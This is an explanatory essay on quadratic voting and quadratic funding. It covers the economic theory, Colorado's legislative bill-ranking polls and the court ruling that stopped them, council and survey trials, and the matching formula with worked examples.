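Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser replaced the money with points in 1979. In their scheme, as Tideman and Plassmann (2016) describe it in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, the government proposes an amount of each public good. Each citizen then requests increases or decreases, and the sum of the squared changes cannot exceed the citizen's points. The government adds up the requests, revises its proposal and repeats this until the requests cancel out. Hylland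 and Zeckhauser wanted to correct a known fault in ordinary point voting, in which each point buys the same amount of influence. A voter who cares slightly more about the library than the lamp does best to put every point on the library, so the points show which one the voter prefers but not how strongly.

Their scheme sets amounts, whereas most ballots are on yes-or-no decisions. Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting for such decisions in 2012, and Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently developed a similar mechanism.

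Tideman and Plassmann also trace a link to the demand-revealing tax. Under that tax, a person who reports a value of X pays the net value the others place on the opposite outcome, if that margin is smaller than X. In a large electorate all small margins are about equally likely, so the average tax is proportional to X²/2, the area of a triangle with base and height X. Quadratic voting replaces this rare, large tax with a small, certain charge that also grows quadratically. Goeree and Zhang scaled the charge so that people would report their exact values, which requires the organiser to know the number of voters and how widely their values vary. Lalley and Weyl's price doesn't require this information, because votes only have to be proportional to values.

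### What Lalley and Weyl proved for large populations

Voters do not all have the same chance of deciding the outcome. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) drops the assumption that they do and works out how self-interested voters would behave. Its model has two options and N voters who pay in money. Each voter has a random value from the same bounded range, independent of the others' values. Everyone knows how likely each value is but not the others' actual values. Everyone votes, cares only about the result and their own money, and acts alone. Near a tie, the outcome has to shift gradually from one option to the other, as it might if a close result led to a recount or a compromise.

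Under these assumptions, the expected loss compared with always choosing the better option shrinks to zero as N grows. This holds in every equilibrium in which people with the same value buy the same number of votes.

If supporters and opponents balance on average, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values, and the number each person buys falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of voters. If one side is ahead on average, nearly everyone still buys in proportion to their values, but the number falls in inverse proportion to the number of voters itself. With ten thousand times as many voters, each person would buy about a tenth as many votes in the first case and a ten-thousandth as many in the second.

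In the second case, a single extreme opponent can defeat a proposal that should pass. If the proposal were so far ahead that no single vote mattered, nobody would pay for votes, and one fierce opponent could buy the election cheaply. But if many opponents were ready to do this, the proposal would not be ahead. In equilibrium, supporters buy just enough votes between them to make a takeover unprofitable for all but the most extreme opponents possible. Such an opponent would buy about as many votes as everyone else combined and defeat the proposal. The chance that the population contains one falls in proportion to 1/N, and so does the expected loss.

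Numerical work by Weyl and Bharat Chandar suggests that quadratic voting loses little in smaller groups too. Lalley and Weyl report that the loss was rarely more than a few percentage points, while majority voting could lose almost all the potential gain. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to choices among several options by voters with limited budgets.

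*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) relaxes the strong assumption that everyone knows how voters' values are distributed. People who favour the option expected to lose then tend to treat their own view as a sign that others share it, so they think the race is closer than their opponents do and buy too many votes. In Weyl's examples, the resulting loss never exceeded 5 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent means choosing the worse option every time. Weyl did not prove these results rigorously, and put his confidence at 90 per cent or more for some and about 75 per cent for others.

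### Rich voters and equal credits

The most obvious objection to selling votes is that rich people can buy more of them. Eguia and Xefteris calculated how much this matters if a given percentage increase in wealth is always worth the same to a person. In 2019, a US household at the 80th percentile had an income of $142,000, and one at the 20th had $28,000. If both cared equally about an issue, the richer household would have about five times as much influence under a quadratic price. If v votes cost v to the power 4 instead, it would have only 1.7 times as much, but the vote would also reflect less of how strongly people felt.

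The refunds compensate poorer voters a little, since heavy buyers pay everyone else. But the payments shrink towards zero as the electorate grows, while the richer household's fivefold advantage remains. Charging wealthier voters more per vote could in theory remove that advantage. On the same assumption, the richer household would have to pay five times as much for each vote, so the organiser would need to know everybody's wealth.

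Equal credits are the simpler remedy, but they change what the vote measures. Money left over after a vote can buy something else, while credits that expire with the ballot cannot, so a voter may as well spend them all. The best plan is still to cast votes in proportion to pu on each issue, but now the votes have to fit the budget. For 100 credits and n issues:

$$v_j = 10 \times \frac{p_j u_j}{\sqrt{(p_1u_1)^2 + \dots + (p_nu_n)^2}}$$

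Suppose Mara and Noor each have 100 credits to spend on a ballot with two issues, and a vote is equally likely to decide either one. Mara values a library extension at €40 and a cycle path at €30, so she casts 8 votes for the library and 6 for the path, using 64 + 36 = 100 credits. Noor values them at €4 and €3 and also casts 8 and 6. Their votes show that both care a third more about the library than about the path, but not that Mara cares ten times as much as Noor about each. On a ballot with only one issue, everybody casts 10 votes, so the result is the same as in a majority vote.

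Some people will see this as a virtue, since it gives Mara and Noor equal influence however strongly they feel. Lalley and Weyl's own model uses credits too, but voters receive a large stock to spend over many minor decisions. Unspent credits keep their value for later votes, so Noor could save hers for something she cares about. The model also requires society to regard the initial division of credits as fair, because it measures total welfare in credits. A one-off ballot with 100 credits that expire can meet only the fairness condition.

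### Who writes the ballot

Because each voter's credits have to cover the whole ballot, adding an issue can change the result on the others. Suppose Mara casts 8 votes for the library extension and two neighbours each cast 3 against, so it passes by 8 to 6. The council then adds a plan to close the school that Mara's children attend, and keeping it open is worth €120 to her. Her best plan is now about 9.2 votes against the closure, 3.1 for the library and 2.3 for the path. If the neighbours don't care about the school, they still cast 6 votes against the library, and it loses even though nobody has changed their mind about it.

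Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, call this kind of manipulation "ballot cramming" and describe two ways outlandish proposals could do damage. Voters might spend so much to defeat them that they have little left for the main questions. Or everyone might assume the proposals will fail and save their votes, so that a small organised group gets one through. Kaplow and Kominers had in mind voters who pay with money and might set themselves a budget for the whole election, but a fixed allowance of credits makes the problem worse because voters cannot add to it.

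Paying with money creates a different temptation, because the payments come back as refunds. A person who expects to buy few votes gains when others buy many. If that person also chooses what goes on the ballot, they gain more from a divisive proposal than from one most people accept, and more from a polarising candidate than from a moderate one. The temptation is strongest in very small groups, because in a large electorate the average payment, and therefore the refund, is tiny. Credits remove it, since nobody receives a refund.

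When several options compete for one place, a voter may also do better by putting more votes on an acceptable compromise than on their favourite. Gibbard's theorem implies that any ballot of credits will have some problem of this kind, and Georgescu and colleagues confirmed this one for quadratic voting.

### Voters who don't calculate

Kaplow and Kominers doubt that anyone would behave as the theory requires in a large election where votes are bought with money. If a voter would gain $10,000 from the preferred side winning, and one more vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, the voter should buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025 under the formula. Someone who has gone to a polling station will probably spend a dollar instead and get one vote. A voter with ten times as much at stake should buy 0.05 votes, but may well spend the same dollar. If most people do this, the outcome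 is the same as under one person, one vote.

A minority of such people can largely determine the result. Kaplow and Kominers imagine a million voters, of whom 250,000 simply buy one vote each. If the other 750,000 calculate carefully and each have $10,000 at stake, by a rough estimate they buy 30,000 votes in total, so they hardly affect the result.

Weyl considers voters who buy more votes than the theory predicts because they overestimate their chance of deciding the result or want to express themselves. If these tendencies are unrelated to which side people are on or how much they care, they largely average out in a large electorate. They can even help, because a larger total makes it harder for one extreme voter to buy the result. They don't average out if one side is more prone to them. Suppose a proposal would bring its supporters €60 in all and cost its opponents €100. If supporters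 think their votes are twice as likely to be decisive as opponents think theirs are, supporters win by 120 to 100.

The disagreement is about whether people who care more would still buy more votes. They might do so without any calculation. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that someone who cares ten times as much might spend $100 instead of $10. That buys about 3.2 times as many votes, so votes would rise only with the square root of intensity, as in the v³ row of the lamp table. Social pressure could matter more. If a religious leader tells followers to spend at least what they put on the collection plate, perhaps $10, each of them casts about 3.2 votes to a neighbour's one. Kaplow and Kominers give no evidence that any of these possibilities would happen.

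They also show that quadratic voting can give too much weight to strong preferences. Suppose people vote only if the benefit of influencing the result exceeds the trouble of voting, which varies at random. Under majority voting, someone who cares twice as much is twice as likely to turn out, so an ordinary count already reflects how much people care. Under quadratic voting, the same person is four times as likely to turn out and also casts twice as many votes, so their expected influence is eight times as great. Kaplow and Kominers think this matters little in practice, because the model also predicts that almost nobody votes in a large election.

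Using credits avoids the problem of tiny payments, since a voter with 100 credits and nothing else to buy has no reason to spend a fraction of one. Voters must still judge which issues are close, and a campaign can still tell its followers how to spend their credits. People can also gain influence by trading votes or voting under several identities, because ten people can cast one vote each for a total of 10 credits, while one person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes.

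The theory also assumes that people know what they want. On some questions, such as which of two flood defences will hold, voters want the same thing but differ in what they know. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, a theoretical study in Management Science, found that a quadratic price can then do worse than a linear one, because the rising price of each extra vote discourages well-informed voters from buying as many votes as their knowledge justifies. Weyl had found an example in which quadratic voting combined people's information and majority voting failed to, so the result depends on who holds the information and how much they have at stake. Lalley and Weyl called uses in politics and company governance "far more speculative" than uses in surveys, and advised against them until people had tried the method on a smaller scale.

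## Quadratic voting in legislatures, city government and surveys

Nearly every public body that has tried quadratic voting has had participants vote with credits instead of money and has treated the results as advisory. The longest trial was in Colorado, where Democrats in the state legislature used it to rank spending bills from 2019 until a judge stopped them in January 2024.

### Ranking 107 bills

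Each spring the Colorado legislature writes a state budget and sets aside a small part of it for programmes proposed in separate bills. In 2019 it set aside about $40 million out of $30.5 billion, and by April more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were pending. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), party leaders usually chose which bills to fund, or members of the majority party picked bills themselves and formed alliances to back one another's. In 2018 Chris Hansen, a Democratic representative from Denver, tried giving each House Democrat 15 votes to cast for 15 bills, but this produced a "big blob" of bills with roughly equal totals.

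The next year Hansen chaired the House committee that handles these bills, and a friend put him in touch with Glen Weyl. That spring the 41 House Democrats each received 100 credits to spend on 107 bills, voting anonymously by computer. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reported that nobody spent all 100 credits on one bill, and many members spread their votes thinly across many bills. This was easy to do because seven votes for a favourite bill used 49 credits, leaving enough for single votes on 51 others.

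The Equal Pay for Equal Work Act came first with 60 votes. Hansen told Wired that the other bills formed "kind of a long tail", in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field*. He was pleased with how clearly the favourites stood out. But the total doesn't show how many members supported the Act, which a leader would want to know before counting on the whole caucus. If no member spent everything on the Act, each could have cast at most nine votes for it, so at least seven members supported it. All 41 might have done so, at one or two votes each.

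Leaders treated the result as advice and reconciled it with a list from the Senate Democrats, who had ranked their favourite bills instead because they feared glitches in the new software. More than 40 bills got money, partly because leaders trimmed the cost of lower priorities. Some funded bills had ranked low in both chambers, including one to overhaul how the state collected sales tax. Referendums on legalising sports betting and on permanently ending taxpayer refunds, two of the session's most important proposals, also drew few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had correctly guessed that these would go ahead anyway and had saved their credits.

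That is how the theory says people should vote, but it makes the ranking hard to interpret. A low total can mean that nobody wants a bill or that everybody thinks it is safe, and only someone who knows the caucus can tell which. A vote for a $10 million bill also used as many credits as a vote for a $50,000 one, so the totals could not show which set of bills would do the most good for $40 million.

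It is hard to say whether the poll improved the final choice. Hansen compared it with the 15-vote ballot of 2018, but the bills were different and the Democrats had since won the Senate, so they no longer had to bargain with Republicans over spending. He conceded that leaders would "undoubtedly" have funded many of the same bills under any procedure. The Senate's ranked ballot is the closest comparison. Rachel Zenzinger, who ran it, thought ranking was "definitely not as cool, but more straightforward". But House members mostly chose House bills and may not have known the Senate's well, so we cannot tell from the two lists which ballot worked better.

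### How the poll spread

RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that Weyl helped to found, promoted the method and later supplied the software. In June 2020, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, groups drawn from several state agencies used quadratic voting to set their goals for the year, after a practice round. A task force of ten public and private agencies used it to sort 19 proposals on mental health and addiction. A proposal for a new state agency won strong support, and the governor endorsed it. In other cases the governor's office did not adopt the results, which disappointed some participants.

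Back in the legislature, the polls grew into an annual routine:

| Year | Who voted | Bills | Money available | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 41 House Democrats | 107 | $40 million | Quadratic, 100 credits, anonymous |
| 2021 | Democrats in both chambers | over 80 | $50 million | Quadratic, anonymous |
| 2022 | The same, with a separate poll of Senate Republicans | dozens | $40 million | Quadratic, anonymous |
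| 2023 | Democrats in both chambers | 140 | $30 million | Quadratic, 99 credits, anonymous |
| 2024 | Democrats in both chambers | over 200 | $25 million | Limited number of picks, names published |

None of these polls were binding, but leaders used them to decide which bills to bring to a vote and which to abandon, according to *QV Polling Method Gains Steam in Colorado State Legislature* (Randaccio and Zeger, 2021), written for RadicalxChange. Hansen says he offered the method to Republicans too, but Colorado Politics (2023) reported that Republicans complained of being left out of the process and having their bills ignored.

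### A secret ballot

The trouble began with a 2022 bill from the Democratic senator Kerry Donovan to spend $3 million a year on a larger team to investigate how wildfires start. The Senate passed it unanimously, but it never got another hearing in the House and died when the session ended. Donovan blamed the bill's low score in the poll. She told the public radio station KUNC that lobbyists knew when the poll would be held and sent members personal emails beforehand. KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022) also reported that Hansen and other leaders had refused to release any results.

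Nobody outside the caucus could check Donovan's explanation, because the scores were secret. Hansen later told KUNC that the results "highly correlate" with which bills pass, but popular bills tend to pass anyway, so the results would correlate even if the poll had no influence. He defended the secrecy, saying it freed members from peer pressure and so revealed what they would really like to fund.

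In 2023 the leaders released totals for the first time, but not each member's votes. KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) reported that wildfire cameras and mental health programmes ranked near the top and a new office for eating disorders near the bottom. That spring a Republican senator proposed making the results public by law, and KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers block effort to require public access to secret survey results* (2023) reported that the Senate rejected the proposal.

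In July 2023 the Public Trust Institute, a conservative nonprofit, and a resident named David Fornof sued the legislature, arguing that the polls broke Colorado's open meetings law, which voters passed in 1972. Judge David Goldberg decided the case on 5 January 2024 and explained his reasoning in Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024).

The legislature's lawyers argued that no meeting had taken place, because each member had voted alone and nobody had discussed the merits of any bill. Goldberg answered that deciding which bills come first is part of making policy. He treated the members' private messages to a vendor, which sent the combined result back to all of them, as one meeting held in stages. The lawyers also argued that a poll which adopts nothing cannot be a secret ballot. Goldberg replied that the members had in effect adopted a position on how to proceed, and that the public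 could not see who had taken which side. He ordered the legislature to stop using the process "without full transparency".

Goldberg objected to the secrecy of the vote. He found that quadratic voting is "a lawful and acceptable practice" when the people using it obey the open government laws, and none of his objections concerned credits or their price. He relied on an earlier case in which a resident had sued a city council for using ordinary secret ballots to fill a vacant seat, so an anonymous show of preferences by any other method would have had the same problem. Some news reports blurred this distinction, including Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*, which said the court had found the "quadratic" system itself illegal. Franz (2024), in *Transparency advocates react to judge's ruling halting secret ballot system*, reported a more accurate reading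 from Representative Bob Marshall, one of the defendants, who said the method was fine as long as members disclosed their votes.

Still, publishing the votes would change how the method works. In Lalley and Weyl's model, voters care only about the result and what they pay. A legislator whose ballot is public also has to consider how it looks to constituents, colleagues and lobbyists, who can check whether she kept a promise to support their bill. Voters are entitled to know how their representatives vote, but quadratic pricing then no longer guarantees that a legislator's votes reflect her own priorities.

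### What replaced it

The Democrats did not take up the judge's offer. In April 2024 they sent their members a Google form that asked for a limited number of top picks in three groups: tax credits, bills costing under $200,000 and bills costing more. Filling it in was optional, and the leaders published every answer with the member's name. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reported that among the more expensive bills, five tied for first place in the Senate and two in the House. The form only let members pick a bill or not, and it brought back some of the bunching that led Hansen to look for another method in 2018. These ties are some of the better evidence for quadratic ballots in Colorado, though they come from a single year.

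The judge's ruling may only have hastened the end of quadratic voting in the Colorado legislature. Senate president Steve Fenberg had already said in July 2023 that Senate Democrats would probably give up the method, according to *Lawmakers' use of anonymous 'quadratic voting' system violates Colorado's open meetings law*. Jeffrey Roberts, who wrote that article, runs the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, which had pressed lawmakers to drop the secret poll. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* dates the project from 2019 to 2023.

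The law has since become more favorable to private polling. In March 2024 the legislature passed a bill that counts its members' discussions of public business as a public meeting only when a quorum takes part at the same time (Wilson, *Colorado lawmakers pass bill to narrow open meetings law for Legislature*). This undercuts Goldberg's finding about a meeting held in stages, though he had also relied on the separate ban on secret ballots. An activist who wanted voters to repeal the new law withdrew his proposal that summer. In 2026 lawmakers rejected another attempt to open their caucuses (Roberts 2026, *Wrap-up*).

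### Councils, a hackathon and a website

In the spring of 2023, residents of a New York City Council district in Harlem voted on twelve projects in an online quadratic poll. RadicalxChange believes it was the first such poll that a US official had opened to a whole constituency. To verify identity, the organisers checked everyone who registered against the voter roll and posted a letter with a unique code to the 80 per cent they found there. The poll was advisory, meant to tell the council member, Kristin Richardson Jordan, what people wanted.

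An affordable housing scheme came first with 136 votes and upgrades to a community centre came last with 66. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* lists all the totals, which add up to 1,087 votes, but not the number of voters or which projects received money. If residents had about 100 credits each, as in Colorado, and could vote only in favour, someone who used them all would have cast between 10 and 34 votes. On those assumptions, roughly 30 to 110 people took part, in a district of some 170,000. The poll showed that a small team can run a verified quadratic vote by post and internet, but it is weak evidence of what Harlem wanted. The housing scheme was also by far the most expensive item, at $1 million, and the ballot made it no harder to support than the $50,000 for composting bins, a mural and a children's play area.

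Nashville's council used quadratic voting in 2022. Forty members each had 100 credits to allocate among more than 50 spending proposals, and the budget committee chair, Burkley Allen, drew on the results for her recommendations. She said they gave her a meaningful order instead of "a bunch of things that got two votes each". In Brazil, the council of Gramado and the city hall of João Pessoa tried the method with a digital identity system that used blockchain technology to confirm who was voting. Gramado's council chairman at the time said his colleagues found it strange at first but later accepted it. These accounts come from the Rockefeller Foundation's *An Unusual Partnership Advances a More Democratic Way To Vote*. The foundation helped fund the work, and its account of the Brazilian trials doesn't include how many people voted or what they decided.

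Taiwan's government has held a Presidential Hackathon every year since 2018, in which teams propose ways to improve public services. Since 2019 the public has voted on the entries, with 99 credits per person. The vote helps decide which teams advance, alongside judges' assessments, and the president commits the government to carrying out the winning ideas. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, liked to explain that 99 credits lead voters to consider more than one project. A voter who casts nine votes for a friend's project spends 81 credits and has 18 left, enough for four votes for another project at a cost of 16. Colorado's 2023 poll also gave members 99 credits, so they could not spend them all on one bill.

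LessWrong, a discussion website mainly about reasoning and artificial intelligence, holds an annual review of its best posts from an earlier year. In the first review, over the winter of 2019–20, established members spent 500 credits each on about 75 nominated posts from 2018, and the organisers used the ranking to choose essays for a printed set of books. Later reviews offered three strengths of vote, which counted as 1, 4 and 9 votes and used 1, 10 and 45 credits. Casting v votes uses v(v + 1)/2 credits, so each extra vote takes one credit more than the last. For large v, this is close to v²/2, so the incentives are almost the same as under the standard quadratic rule.

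The Taiwanese and LessWrong votes had direct consequences, while those in Colorado, Harlem and Nashville informed a person who then made the decision. The organisers mostly reported that the results were clear or that people liked voting, but showing whether a group chose better than it would have by a show of hands requires comparing the two methods on the same questions.

### Four California propositions

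Casella and Sanchez (2019) tested quadratic voting against majority voting and storable votes in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*. Under storable votes, an alternative that Casella had proposed, each person casts one ordinary vote on every issue and adds a single bonus vote on an issue of their choice.

An experiment in May 2016 recruited 647 Californians on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After unusable answers were removed, 306 people remained in the storable votes sample and 313 in the quadratic sample. Participants considered four propositions that might have appeared on the state's November ballot. One would have allowed bilingual classes in public schools again, and another would have made the police report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities. The others concerned teachers' tenure and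 public votes on very large building projects. Each person said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance. To give the answers real consequences, the experimenters promised $250 to an organisation working for each proposition that passed.

Casella and Sanchez feared that a full quadratic ballot would confuse people in a quick online task, so they had each voter choose one of four colours of vote. A voter could have four blue votes with a weight of 1 each, three green votes of 1.2, two yellow votes of 1.5 or one red vote of 2. The weights approximate what four credits buy when a voter spreads them evenly. Four credits on one issue buy √4 = 2 votes, and two credits on each of two issues buy √2, or about 1.4, votes apiece. A voter who cared a lot about one proposition and a little about the rest could not express this, because all votes of the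 same colour had the same weight.

In both samples, all three methods gave the same result on every proposition. The closest was the immigration measure, which lost in the quadratic sample by 136 to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 under the quadratic count.

A single election is weak evidence, so Casella and Sanchez simulated more. They drew new electorates at random from each sample, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and reran the four votes 10,000 times. They scored each result on a scale where 0 is what a coin toss would achieve and 100 means that every proposition goes to the side with more importance points. They repeated this under four assumptions about behaviour: simulated voters copied the real choices, followed a statistical description of them, voted as well as they could, or did so only half the time and otherwise voted at random. The table shows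 averages across all four.

| | Score, majority voting | Score, new method | Simulations in which a minority won at least once | Share of those in which welfare fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storable votes, original samples | 72 | 86 | 35% | 11% |
| Quadratic voting, original samples | 95 | 98 | 30% | 31% |
| Storable votes, adjusted samples | 84 | 91 | 29% | 22% |
| Quadratic voting, adjusted samples | 91 | 98 | 38% | 17% |

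Both methods beat majority voting on average. In the original samples, a minority win was nearly three times as likely to lower total welfare under quadratic voting as under storable votes, a result Casella and Sanchez report in their abstract. This gap was largely due to chance differences between the samples. Majority voting already served the quadratic voting sample well, so there were few mistakes to correct, and a minority win was more likely to lower welfare. When they adjusted both samples to have the same mix of views on immigration, a minority win was less likely to lower welfare under quadratic voting than under storable votes. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all simulations in which a minority won and welfare fell. This share was about 9 per cent for quadratic voting and 4 per cent for storable votes in the original samples, and about 6 per cent for both after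 the adjustment.

The evidence that either method beats majority voting is also weaker than the scores make it look. In the original simulations, none of the differences in average score was statistically significant. Ten thousand reruns do not make up for a starting sample of about 300 people recruited from one website. Everyone also had the same 100 importance points, so a person whose family might face deportation counts as much as one with no stake in any of the four questions. Ballots with equal credits also treat everyone's stakes as equal, so the score could not be used to detect any harm this does.

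Casella and Sanchez suggested also giving each person an ordinary vote on every proposition, which gives the majority a little extra weight. In their simulations, this removed many harmful minority wins with almost no loss of average welfare.

### Surveys

Surveys usually measure opinion on a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Respondents can strongly agree with every statement. A quadratic survey gives them limited credits to spend for or against each statement, which forces them to set priorities.

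In 2017 David Quarfoot and colleagues gave several thousand Americans a quadratic survey, a Likert survey or both. The Likert answers clustered at the two ends and in the middle of the scale, while the quadratic answers formed something closer to a bell curve. This difference alone shows little about people's actual views, since a budget stops them from expressing extreme positions on every issue even if they hold them.

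A better test is to compare survey answers with what people do. In 2021, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, one of them on public opinion, comparing quadratic and Likert answers with choices in which respondents had a reason to be honest. The quadratic answers matched those choices more closely, provided that people had enough credits. Charlotte Cavaillé, Daniel Chen and Karine Van der Straeten found that the quadratic format also better separates the issues people care about most.

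These experiments compare a scale without a budget to a budget with quadratic pricing, so they cannot separate the effect of the budget from that of the pricing. Casella and Sanchez simply asked people to divide 100 points, and a survey could do the same. Point voting is known to give voters a reason to put all their points on one issue, but that reason is absent in a survey whose answers decide nothing. The argument for quadratic pricing is about influencing results, so applying it to surveys requires further evidence.

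Better survey answers might still lead to better decisions if politicians used them. Bassetti, Chen and Dias tested this in a district of Brisbane, Australia, in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* They surveyed residents about ten local issues, randomly assigning each suburb a Likert or a quadratic survey. City councillors received a summary of the results from one type of survey or the other, and the researchers then observed how they voted.

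Councillors tended to vote as residents wished. On scales from 0 to 1, a one-point rise in residents' support was associated with a rise in councillors' support of about 0.71 among those who saw Likert summaries and 0.74 among those who saw quadratic ones. Both slopes were significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the difference between them is far too small to mean anything in a study of about 25 councillors. Bassetti and colleagues call the result encouraging because the new format did no harm, but a trial this small would probably have missed a moderate harm or benefit. They expected more than 500 residents to answer but do not report how many did. They note that councillors may follow their party whatever residents say, in which case no survey format would make much difference.

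### How hard the ballot is

Legislators and councillors complained about the arithmetic. Some of the Colorado members "had to remind themselves what a square was", Hansen said, and Allen recalled people in Nashville calling the method too complicated. Software now does the sums, and RadicalxChange's version shows credits as blocks that voters group together, but voters still have to weigh the trade-offs themselves. A voter who drops from nine votes to eight on a favourite gets back 17 credits, enough for four votes on something else. Voters who don't notice this will have less influence than they could.

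Mistakes of this kind can reduce a voter's influence, since credits concentrated on one item yield fewer votes than credits spread across several. Some voters may concentrate their credits because they care about only one thing, but if people who find the ballot confusing tend to do it, their neighbours end up with more say overall. About 18 per cent of Harlem's voters did not spend all their credits, even after an on-screen warning. RadicalxChange took this as a sign that some had not fully understood, though a few may have run out of projects they liked.

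In the California experiment, 40 per cent of the quadratic sample chose the single red vote, and about half of the colour choices did not fit the best rule Casella and Sanchez could find to link them to the importance points. People were more consistent about where they put their votes, which mostly went to the issues they had marked as important. In the simulations, quadratic voting kept its lead over majority voting even when voters acted at random half the time, so evenly spread confusion may do limited damage. The simulations did not cover confusion that is more common on one side of an issue than on the other.

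Long ballots make voting harder, and Colorado's had up to 140 items. In 2025 Cheng and colleagues tested a remedy in a laboratory study of about forty people, who divided support among either 6 or 24 public causes. Some used a plain list, while others sorted the causes into rough groups by how much they cared about them before spending their credits. Those who sorted first spent more time on each option and moved around the list less while voting. The researchers also saw them put less effort into operating the ballot and more into working out what they wanted. LessWrong had used a similar design in its first review, where voters put posts into broad categories before fine-tuning the numbers. The laboratory study measured effort and behaviour, so it doesn't show that sorting made the answers more accurate.

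After Harlem, RadicalxChange itself advised organisers of public votes to treat the results as possibly unrepresentative until they are confident that the entire public understands a new procedure.

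## Quadratic funding: the matching formula and its limits

A quadratic ballot can rank a list of projects, but somebody has to write the list first, and the vote totals don't show how much money each project should get. Under quadratic funding, anybody can propose a project, people give their own money to the ones they like, and a sponsor adds a match that depends on how many people gave and how much. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, Zoë Hitzig, then an economist at Harvard, and Weyl proposed the rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). They wanted a system as flexible as a market, where new projects need nobody's vote, but without the reward for free riding.

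### The formula

If n people give a project the amounts $c_1$ to $c_n$, its total funding F is the square of the sum of the square roots of their donations:

$$F = \left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n}\right)^2$$

The match is F minus the donations. The table applies this to three projects that each raised $100. The last column shows each project's share of a $1,000 matching pool, divided in proportion to the full matches, which total $10,200.

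| Project | Donations | Sum of square roots | Total funding | Full match | Share of a $1,000 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $971 |
| B | 1 of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| C | 4 of $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 | $29 |

*Some thoughts on quadratic funding* reproduces a diagram by Buterin that shows the arithmetic with squares. In C's case, each donation is a square with an area of 25 and sides of 5, and the four squares sit corner to corner along the diagonal of a bigger square with sides of 20 and an area of 400. The donations cover 100 of that area, and the match is the remaining 300.

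Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, also writes the match as a sum over all pairs of donors, where each pair adds twice the square root of the product of their two donations. Project C has six pairs worth $50 each, A has 4,950 pairs worth $2 each, and B has none. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of donors, so the sponsor's bill does too. If A had a thousand donors of $1 instead of a hundred, its full match would be $999,000.

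Doubling every donation doubles the total, so the choice of currency makes no difference. Splitting a project reduces its funding. If A's supporters broke into two groups of fifty, each group would get $2,500 in total funding, and together they would get half as much as before. A lone donor gets no match, so someone who donates to a project that benefits only themselves is buying a private good at full price.

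### Why it can give the right amount

The street lamp provides the efficient amount of light when one more hour is worth €1 to the five households combined, which is what that hour costs. Suppose this happens at 100 hours a month. Quadratic funding leads self-interested donors to fund those 100 hours.

Let S be the sum of the square roots of all the donations, so that F = S². If donor i gives slightly more, F rises by $S/\sqrt{c_i}$ for every extra euro given, which is the slope of the formula. Each of those euros is worth $MB_i$ (the donor's marginal benefit) to the donor, who keeps giving until the last euro brings back exactly one euro of benefit:

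$$MB_i \times \frac{S}{\sqrt{c_i}} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad MB_i = \frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{S}$$

Each donor's marginal benefit is therefore equal to their share of the sum of square roots. All the shares add up to one, so the marginal benefits do too. One more euro of funding costs one euro, and this is the condition for efficient provision. On the street, the donations that satisfy it are these:

| | Value of the next hour | Donation | Square root | Funding added by an extra euro |
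|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 cents | €16 | 4 | €2.50 |
| Ben | 30 cents | €9 | 3 | €3.33 |
| Cara, Dev and Eli, each | 10 cents | €1 | 1 | €10 |

The square roots add up to 10, so the street gets €100 for electricity, €28 from the households and €72 from the sponsor. Another hour of light costs Ana 40 cents and Dev 10, which is what it is worth to each of them. If all the households paid their prices for another hour on all 100 hours, they would cover the whole bill. But the formula sets those prices only for the last hour, and the average hour costs each household much less, so the sponsor has to make up the difference.

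Other powers don't have this effect. Suppose that whenever the hours double, the next hour is worth half as much to everybody. Without a match, Ana would buy 40 hours and the others would give nothing. If the formula used the power 1.5 instead of 2, with the corresponding root, the street would get 53 hours. With the power 3, it would get 453. Freitas and Maldonado (2022) show in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* that, in general, if everyone donates, powers below 2 provide too little of the good and powers above 2 provide too much.

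The derivation assumes that each person cares only about their own benefit and money, knows what the others will give, and can afford the gift that is best for them. It also assumes that somebody else pays for the match.

### Who pays for the match

With two or more donors there is always a match to pay. If a foundation pays it, the households can ignore the cost. If the street pays it through an equal tax, each household owes €14.40 on top of its donation. Compared with leaving Ana to buy 40 hours on her own, the street as a whole gains about €32. But Cara, Dev and Eli each lose about €6, since the extra 60 hours are worth about €9 to each of them and they each pay €15.40 in donation and tax. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that an equal tax may be a problem when a project's benefits are very uneven. They assume society has already dealt with fairness by redistributing wealth in some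 other way.

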